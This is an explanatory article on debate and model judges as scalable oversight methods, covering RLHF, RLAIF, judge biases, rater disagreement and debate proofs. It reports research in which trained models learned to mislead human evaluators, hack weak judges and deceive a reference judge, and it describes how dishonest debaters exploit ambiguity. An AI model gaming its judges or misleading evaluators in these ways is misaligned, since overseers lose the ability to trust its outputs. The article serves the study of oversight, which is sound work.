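# AI debate and model judges as oversight methods, and the problem of human disagreement

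## How debate and model judges supervise AI, and why people disagree

Debate and model judging are two ways of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose work people find hard to check. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it, and a judge, either a person or another AI, decides who wins. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater, with or without a debate to read. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate and train AI systems. Researchers class both methods as scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018, along with a theorem about how far it could extend what a limited judge can decide.

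### Where human ratings give out

The older method relies on human raters who label or compare outputs. It works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of an AI writing a big report on public policy. A reader who doesn't understand the science or the implications can't reliably tell which of two drafts is better, and so can't push the system towards better drafts.

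Accuracy is hard to judge even in text much simpler than a policy report. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with web access. Over 1,918 sentences, the raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%), and sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The labels used to measure accuracy also came from human raters, who were more careful.

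Even careful human raters may not be enough to supervise systems that outperform people across the board. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that humans may be unable to judge efficiently whether such a system behaved well, or whether its justification for its actions is sound.

### One prompt in four arrangements

According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), even people with sound general beliefs about masks find it hard to judge questions like whether a homemade cloth mask blocks viral aerosols less well than a surgical mask.

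In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to a question and a rater marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly raters would rate an answer. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes the first model more likely to write answers that score well. Raters therefore influence this stage only through the reward model, and nobody reads most of the answers used in it.

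This makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities: what developers want (a correct answer), what a hurried human approves of, and what the training run computes. Each is used in place of the one before it because it is easier to obtain. They trained small models, of about seven billion parameters, and gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF made the models better at seeming right, although nobody had asked them to do this. Evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after RLHF, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

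Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the rater with a model judge. The model answers the mask question, the judge reads the question and answer, and either its score serves as the reward or its comparisons are used to train a reward model. This is cheap, and it works for tasks that have no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think a natural path for AI development is to have each generation of models judge the next. The judge would then be weaker than the model it judges. They expect this to be when judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors, is worst. When they trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge, its reward kept climbing after its accuracy had begun to fall.

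Consultancy is mostly an experimental baseline. A single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. The experimenters usually assign that answer so that it is wrong half the time, which means the consultant would argue in half of all sessions that the cloth mask is just as good. In Rahman and colleagues' version, the consultant makes its case, answers the judge's questions and offers final evidence, and then the judge says true or false. Experimenters normally use the verdict to measure the judge's accuracy, not to train a model. Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF, since both have one persuader and no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person looks at one model's answer and decides whether to accept it.

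When consultancy is the baseline for debate, a consultant that has to defend an answer it would never have given may mislead the judge more than a real assistant would, which makes debate look better by comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, where the model works out its own answer and argues for it. The meaning of a reported gap between debate and consultancy depends on which version the experimenters chose.

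In debate with assigned sides, one system argues that the cloth mask is worse and the other that it isn't. They answer each other over several rounds, and the judge picks a side. The other common form has a generator and a critic. The generator writes that the cloth mask filters less and explains why, the critic looks for a flaw (perhaps the answer ignores how many layers the cloth has), and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both roles under different prompts, and the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If a fraction *r* of the votes favours the generator, the generator receives *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains whatever the generator loses, which is supposed to discourage bluffing. Rahman and colleagues describe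 this as a bet that keeping up a consistent deception is harder than exposing one.

(The word has another use in the AI literature, as Elasky and colleagues note. Several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. There is no judge, and oversight isn't the point.)

### A verdict as a measurement and as a reward

If the judge accepts a wrong answer about masks during an evaluation, one entry in a table is wrong. When the verdict is used as a reward, the same mistake makes the model slightly more likely to answer that way again. Training then produces thousands more answers and reinforces those the judge rates highly, whether for good or bad reasons.

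Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Imagine two judges that are each right on 95% of test answers. One makes mistakes at random, while the other accepts any answer that cites a study, even one that doesn't exist. Their test scores are the same, but training against the second judge rewards a model for inventing studies. Answers that cite invented studies, which were rare in the test, may soon be most of what that judge grades.

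An ordinary accuracy score counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers equally. But Elasky and colleagues observe that wrongly accepting an answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting one only withholds reward from good work.

A judge can even be right and teach nothing. One common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

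advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the judge gives all eight answers in a group the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if the scores are correct. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge's rewards tie, separately from how often its judgments are correct.

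There is direct evidence that a model judge's agreement with a reference judge does not predict how well it works as a reward in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two sorts of model judge to imitate a stronger reference judge, one that reasoned in writing before scoring and one that scored straight away. After this training, the two agreed with the reference judge to a fairly similar degree, but they produced very different models when used as rewards. The judges that scored straight away led to ordinary reward hacking. The reasoning judges led to models that the reference judge rated very highly, and at least some of those models had learned to deceive it.

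### Why raters disagree

So far, the mask question has had a correct answer, and an accurate judge has been one that found it. But raters also disagree for other reasons. In those cases, accuracy either means something else or is undefined until someone makes a further decision.

The mask question is about a disputed factual claim, one that evidence settles but part of the public rejects. Some people are simply wrong about it. The claim has a ground truth, meaning an answer fixed independently of the judge. Rahman and colleagues took their ground truth from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against scientific articles. They count a judge as accurate when its final verdict matches the dataset's label, regardless of how many people share that verdict. If six raters in ten reject a true claim, a judge that sides with the majority is wrong, and even a unanimous panel can be wrong.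 Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement can show that a measurement is repeatable but should not be treated as evidence that it is correct.

Whether the remark "You'd have to be an idiot to vote for that bill" is toxic depends on the instructions raters are given. It is toxic if the instructions define toxicity as any insulting language, but not if they define it as an attack on a particular person, and many instructions don't specify. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one rating of an item is correct under the instructions given. A rater may see that both "yes" and "no" are defensible but pick one because the form allows only one answer. An even split could therefore come from two groups who each think the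 other is mistaken, or from raters who all accept both answers and choose more or less at random.

The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their disagreements to find out which were real. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted each other's as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment.

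For a remark like the one about the bill, matching a single "correct" label is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. Guerdan and colleagues propose checking whether the judge finds the same set of defensible ratings that people do. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat remarks with more than one defensible rating. A moderator might remove everything that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a researcher counting clear abuse might leave out remarks that are toxic on only some readings. Often it is better to rewrite the instructions, which removes much of the disagreement.

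Disagreement is less likely to go away when raters judge whether an assistant should write a satire of a religion for a user who asks for one. Two raters can read the request the same way, know the same facts about the religion and the likely audience, and still disagree because one gives more weight to free expression and the other to respect for what people hold sacred. This is a contested question, meaning that informed people still disagree about it after seeing the same evidence and arguments. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from people's own belief systems as signal that researchers should record, and treats mistakes and unclear guidelines as sources of noise. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions here as well. Clearer instructions can get raters to apply one stated standard, but they can't show that the standard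 was the right one.

A judge can still be scored for accuracy on the satire question, but someone has to choose what it should match, such as the developer's written policy, the majority view in a named population, or the particular user's view. If 60% of a country would allow the satire, a judge that always says "allow" matches the majority label every time and a randomly chosen citizen 60% of the time, and no judge limited to a single verdict can do better. Neither figure shows that allowing the satire is correct.

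Real items mix these sources of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording can divide people along group lines because different groups read it differently. Asking the same raters again some weeks later helps a little, since careless errors are more likely to change than convictions. But a firmly held false belief about masks will be as stable as a firmly held view about satire. Misjudging the source of disagreement can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who took widespread disagreement for bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, though the task was more likely at fault.

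### What carries over

Nearly all experiments on debate use questions with a known answer, because researchers can't count the judge's mistakes without one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such questions, including their own mathematics problems, are the ones that least need a judge. If the settings they care about had answer labels, developers would train on those labels instead. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate transfer to domains without verifiable ground truth, where they suspect that a persuasive or flattering argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues, who worked with code and logic puzzles, also call transfer to fuzzier tasks a hypothesis. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety argument.

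One reply is that if debate produced a reliably truthful system, that would be enough, because people could ask it what the right thing to do is. Michael disagrees because he thinks nobody has a supervision signal for such value-laden questions. He also argues that because people's values differ, a debater can't know which arguments are relevant without knowing whose values the answer should serve.

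Some findings seem more likely than others to hold for questions with no correct answer. A judge that prefers longer answers will presumably prefer them on any subject. The case for debate is less likely to hold, because it relies on falsehoods being easier to attack than to defend. One side of a debate about masks has to defend a falsehood, but both sides of a debate about the satire can argue using only true statements, and the judge still has to choose between them. How widely any result on debate or model judges applies therefore depends on whether it relied on the question having a correct answer.

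## How model judges score, and how consistent they are

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with instructions in its prompt. Its verdict can change depending on what users ask it for and how they turn its reply into a number.

### From an answer to a number

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three judging formats that later work has kept. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, often out of ten. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading scales better, but its scores can miss small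 differences and are likely to drift when the developer switches to a new judge model.

The reference solution matters because a judge can accept a mistake that it wouldn't make on its own. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When told to work out the answer before grading, it failed in 6 cases, and its working often repeated the error from the answers it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call and pasted that solution into the judging prompt, it failed in 3.

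Many tasks have no reference solution to give the judge, so developers write down what they want instead. A rubric lists criteria for one task, such as whether the answer mentions how many layers the mask has, while a set of principles covers everything a model writes. The judge can read the whole list in one call and give a single verdict, or it can check each rule in a separate call. According to Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, which cites papers from 2022 to 2024 on this point, training pipelines typically sample individual rules, ask about each one separately and combine the verdicts into a reward. A judge may still interpret the same rubric differently depending on the prompt, which Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, list among the recurrent failures of rubric scoring.

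A verdict of "A is better" doesn't show how close the call was. One way to measure this is to compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. If "A" gets 0.06 and "B" gets 0.02, with the rest spread over other words, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, and a reward model can train on 0.75 instead of 1. This works badly when the judge reasons in writing first, because it has usually named a winner by the end of its reasoning, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. The alternative is to run the judge several times and count the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes per exchange.

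Some newer judges, called typed decision models, return only probabilities. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of these models, most of which are language models retrained to give a probability for each allowed answer. They were more consistent than the language-model judges of 2026 and 37 times cheaper. Their probabilities can also be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the verdicts they give with 70% confidence are right. But irrelevant cues still affected their verdicts, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

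The order of the answers can also affect a pairwise judge's choice. The cautious fix is to ask twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Randomising the order needs only one call and cancels the bias on average, but leaves it in each individual verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that asking twice lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, because it threw away correct verdicts.

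### Constitutional AI and the rule lists that followed

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) combined several of these techniques in a full RLAIF pipeline at Anthropic. The researchers wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful outputs. For harmlessness, humans supplied 16 principles, which the researchers say they chose ad hoc, and a few worked examples.

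In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to bait it into bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a new principle each time, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

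In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges them. The judge receives the conversation, one of the 16 principles and the two answers as options A and B, and its normalised probabilities for A and B become the label. The researchers collected 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

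They also tried letting the judge reason in writing first. This pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and training on them made the assistant's answers more extreme. Training worked better when they limited every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that even a confident verdict for A counted as only 0.6.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favored this assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer reasoned refusals to evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also led to a form of reward hacking, in which the assistant could become overly harsh or add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

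The rule lists have since grown. Liao and colleagues count two that are official, current and public: OpenAI's from 2025 and Anthropic's from January 2026. Both rank some rules above others. The simplified version of OpenAI's list that they tested has 57 rules. Publishing a list lets outsiders see what a judge should look for, but the verdict still depends heavily on how the judge interprets the rules. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* applied an adapted version of Anthropic's rules to 5,000 scenarios from real chats. For 20 of the 56 rules, judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

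### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence for a judge is how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 90% of answers good and agree on 80% of them. That sounds decent, but for 100 answers the counts have to be these:

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 80 | 10 |
| Rater 1: bad | 10 | 0 |

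The raters never agree that an answer is bad. Cohen's kappa takes this into account by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with *p*ₑ, the agreement one would expect if each rater kept the same proportions but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If each rater had called half of the answers good, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

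The claim that model judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions, a set called MT-bench, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties, and the GPT-4 figure also leaves out pairs where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. With all of these included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, so GPT-4 still matched human agreement, but at a much lower level. Agreement also rose from 70% when the models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

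In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers on the same benchmark in *Reliability without Validity*. The judges matched the human label in 79% to 85% of cases, again excluding ties, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because the percentages exclude ties and the kappas include them. On the same assumption about chance, Zheng and colleagues' 66% agreement, which includes ties, gives a kappa of roughly 0.49, close to the best scores of 2026.

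Agreement with human preferences on MT-bench has hardly improved with better models. GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.451, and the much newer GPT-5.4 has 0.457. Judges have improved far more on questions with a correct answer. In *JudgeBench* (2024), judges pick the objectively correct answer of two. A GPT-4o judge scored about 57% when the benchmark came out, not far above guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96% in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A plausible reason for the smaller improvement on MT-bench is that people disagree with one another about its answers, which limits how far any judge can agree with them.

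### Repeating the question

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistently model judges choose between the same two answers. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a pair matched its majority verdict for that pair. On about half of the pairs, 3% of verdicts differed from the majority, while on the other half an average of 24% did. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers (both sides averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately), so consistency on ordinary pairs may well be higher. The order of the answers also varied between runs, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

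Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero cut dissent from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of several verdicts also helps. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 87% of the time, and a majority of eleven votes matched it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the pairs, it took fifteen votes to reach 90%.

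Voting over repeated runs can't remove differences between judges. After 50 runs each, the two judges preferred the same answer in 22 of the 29 pairs (76%, kappa 0.51). Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since 22 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 88%, and both judges are older models from one company.

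A panel of different judges may be no more accurate than the best single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, could judge whether a student model's answer was correct. Each judge had the reference answer in its prompt. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is half the standard error of about 0.12, so it is no evidence of an improvement. Voting couldn't help much because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

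Having the judges criticise one another's verdicts before voting made the results worse, and no group did better than its strongest member alone. Phi-4's lead didn't carry over to rating open-ended conversations, where it came ninth of the 16 when measured against the scores of two much larger models.

Verdicts also change with the number of rules a judge has to apply. Liao and colleagues gave six judges 500 scenarios and the 57 rules from OpenAI's list. The judges checked each rule in a separate call, then checked in another call whether the response broke any of them. In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it contained all 57 rules. Checking the rules separately and checking them together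 gave different results in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with the full list.

Some of that growth may come simply from the number of checks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses under each rule, and its errors are independent, 57 separate checks will flag about 44% of harmless responses at least once. But the researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule, where errors can't accumulate this way. The judge's verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. One of the affected rules, which OpenAI's document places at its highest level of authority, tells a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

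Requiring judges to write a verdict on each rule before their overall verdict made three more consistent and two less. Training Gemma 4 31B with GRPO helped more. The researchers rewarded the model when its verdict on the full list matched its own rule-by-rule verdicts, and its inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 71% to 38%. They say training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid. OpenAI's rules have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter or the more lenient reading is correct. Rewriting the rules with explicit priorities and exemptions also reduced the inconsistency, with the advantage that a person can read and dispute the choice.

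### Order, length and self-preference

Position bias has shrunk in some of the strongest judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had models judge pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude v1 in 24%. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of five current language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but did change the verdicts of all eight typed decision models.

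Judges were much less consistent in other recent measurements. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured a reversal rate of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on long pieces of writing.

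The size of the position bias depends on the task as well as the judge, so testing a judge on one task may not reveal its bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half on MT-bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the least biased judge and 19 for the most biased. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those picks were for the second position.

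Length bias also seems to have fallen, although the tests from 2023 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. In the 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, a correlation over ordinary answers can miss a bias because longer answers also differ in quality. Padding the same answer is a more direct test.

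Formatting may now influence model judges more than length does. *Judging the Judges* compared answers with and without markdown, the headings and bullet points common in chatbot replies. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They considered this inconclusive because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited. A controlled experiment is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality. Self-preference can also confound studies of other biases. GPT-4o-mini appeared to favour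 the first answer in Yagubyan's experiment, but it had written one answer in every pair, so a preference for its own writing may explain part of the result. The 2026 audits by Norman and colleagues and by Lukassen and colleagues don't measure self-preference, and the 2023 figures from Zheng and colleagues describe models that developers have long since replaced.

### Consistency and correctness

When a question has a correct answer, a judge's inconsistency limits its accuracy. Suppose a judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and reverses its choice on a fraction *f* of pairs when the order of the answers changes. Exactly one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is right, so its average accuracy over both orders is at most 1 − *f*/2. A judge that reverses 53% of its choices can be right at most 73.5% of the time.

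A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since it can make the same mistakes every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, and also the largest position bias. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B give 300 answers a score out of 100, three times each. It repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human scores doesn't explain the difference. The judge was small and old, and the answers came from a tiny model, so the numbers are weak evidence about current judges.

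Wang, Liu and colleagues, several of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) that model judges and reward models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Such a judge can do well on both consistency and accuracy, then fail on answers where its bad reasons no longer lead to the right verdict.

On contested questions, such as the request for a satire of a religion, inconsistency does not limit a judge's accuracy, because neither of two contradictory verdicts has to be the correct one. An unstable verdict may just mean that the request is a close call under the judge's instructions. If the judge allows the satire in all 50 runs, the developer learns only that this prompt reliably produces that verdict, since a judge that refused it 50 times would be just as consistent.

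## Proofs about debate when the judge is reliable

The mathematical work on debate assumes a judge who is always right about simple questions. The aim is to determine how much harder a question the judge can settle by watching a debate, and what the debaters must be able to do for the honest one to win.

### Following the dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step. An opponent who knows which step is false can point to it, and the two then argue about that step alone. If the judge still can't tell who is right, the first debater must break the step into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one of those to dispute. This repeats until the disputed step is simple enough to check, so the judge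 never has to read the rest of the argument.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, disputes a wrong one. She then splits that half in the same way.

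| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks Alice's four additions and whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Bob wins. The judge doesn't need to know any of the true counts. If Alice had started with six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have lost at the last number whichever halves he disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers below 2³⁰⁰ takes 300 rounds, even though no computer could test that many numbers one by one.

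The debaters also have to stick to their answers. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best choice. This rule keeps a debate short because the debaters follow only one line of argument.

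To prove a theorem about this game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a program can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI shows it a proposed solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. With two debaters taking turns, Alice can force a win on a question *q* exactly when

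there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

Here *x*₁ and *x*₃ are Alice's statements, *x*₂ is Bob's reply, and *H* is the judge's program, which outputs 1 if it accepts Alice's answer. Complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. So for each of these problems, some polynomial-time judge ensures that the right answer always wins if both debaters play perfectly.

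Board games make this less surprising. In Go with a limit on the number of turns, whether the first player can force a win depends on an enormous tree of possible games. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing once, and the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score.

Perfect play is a very strong assumption. Bob could pick the correct half to dispute each time only because he knew the true counts, and for large numbers nobody knows a fast way to find them. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

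### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove a result for an honest debater with less computing power. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and the judge does far less work than the debaters. The judge here consists of a simple program that applies the rules and a human oracle that supplies the human answers on which the debate finally rests. The debaters use their training to predict those answers, so people spend time only on the judge's questions to the oracle.

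In the basic protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions to the human oracle doesn't depend on the length of the argument. If an AI drafts a long contract, for example, people could supervise it by reading a small, fixed number of sentences.

The protocol relies on cross-examination, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes as a remedy for ambiguity. A dishonest debater can use a vague term and later give it whichever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a debater that hasn't settled on one meaning risks contradicting itself. If the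 debater is a language model, the system can instead run the same model again without the later messages in its prompt.

Cross-examination also lets debate settle more problems when the debaters are unlimited. It extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. When the debaters are limited, cross-examination reduces the judge's work. In the 2023 protocol without cross-examination, that work grows with the memory the whole computation needs. With cross-examination, the judge can look up a single line of Alice's argument, and the work depends mostly on the length of one question to the oracle.

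People can answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge puts the question to raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4.

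How close it has to be depends on how much small shifts in the human answers can change the review's conclusion, since tiny errors at every step could add up. The proof uses a number *K* to bound this effect. If no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most *K* × δ. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² and, for a fixed *K*, doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It may still be large, since with *K* = 1 the constants in the published protocol would require millions of answers to the one disputed question. Constants like these are usually much larger than necessary, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

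A more serious limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. The alternative is to go back to splitting the argument piece by piece, as in the prime-counting debate, so that the debaters spell out only the disputed part.

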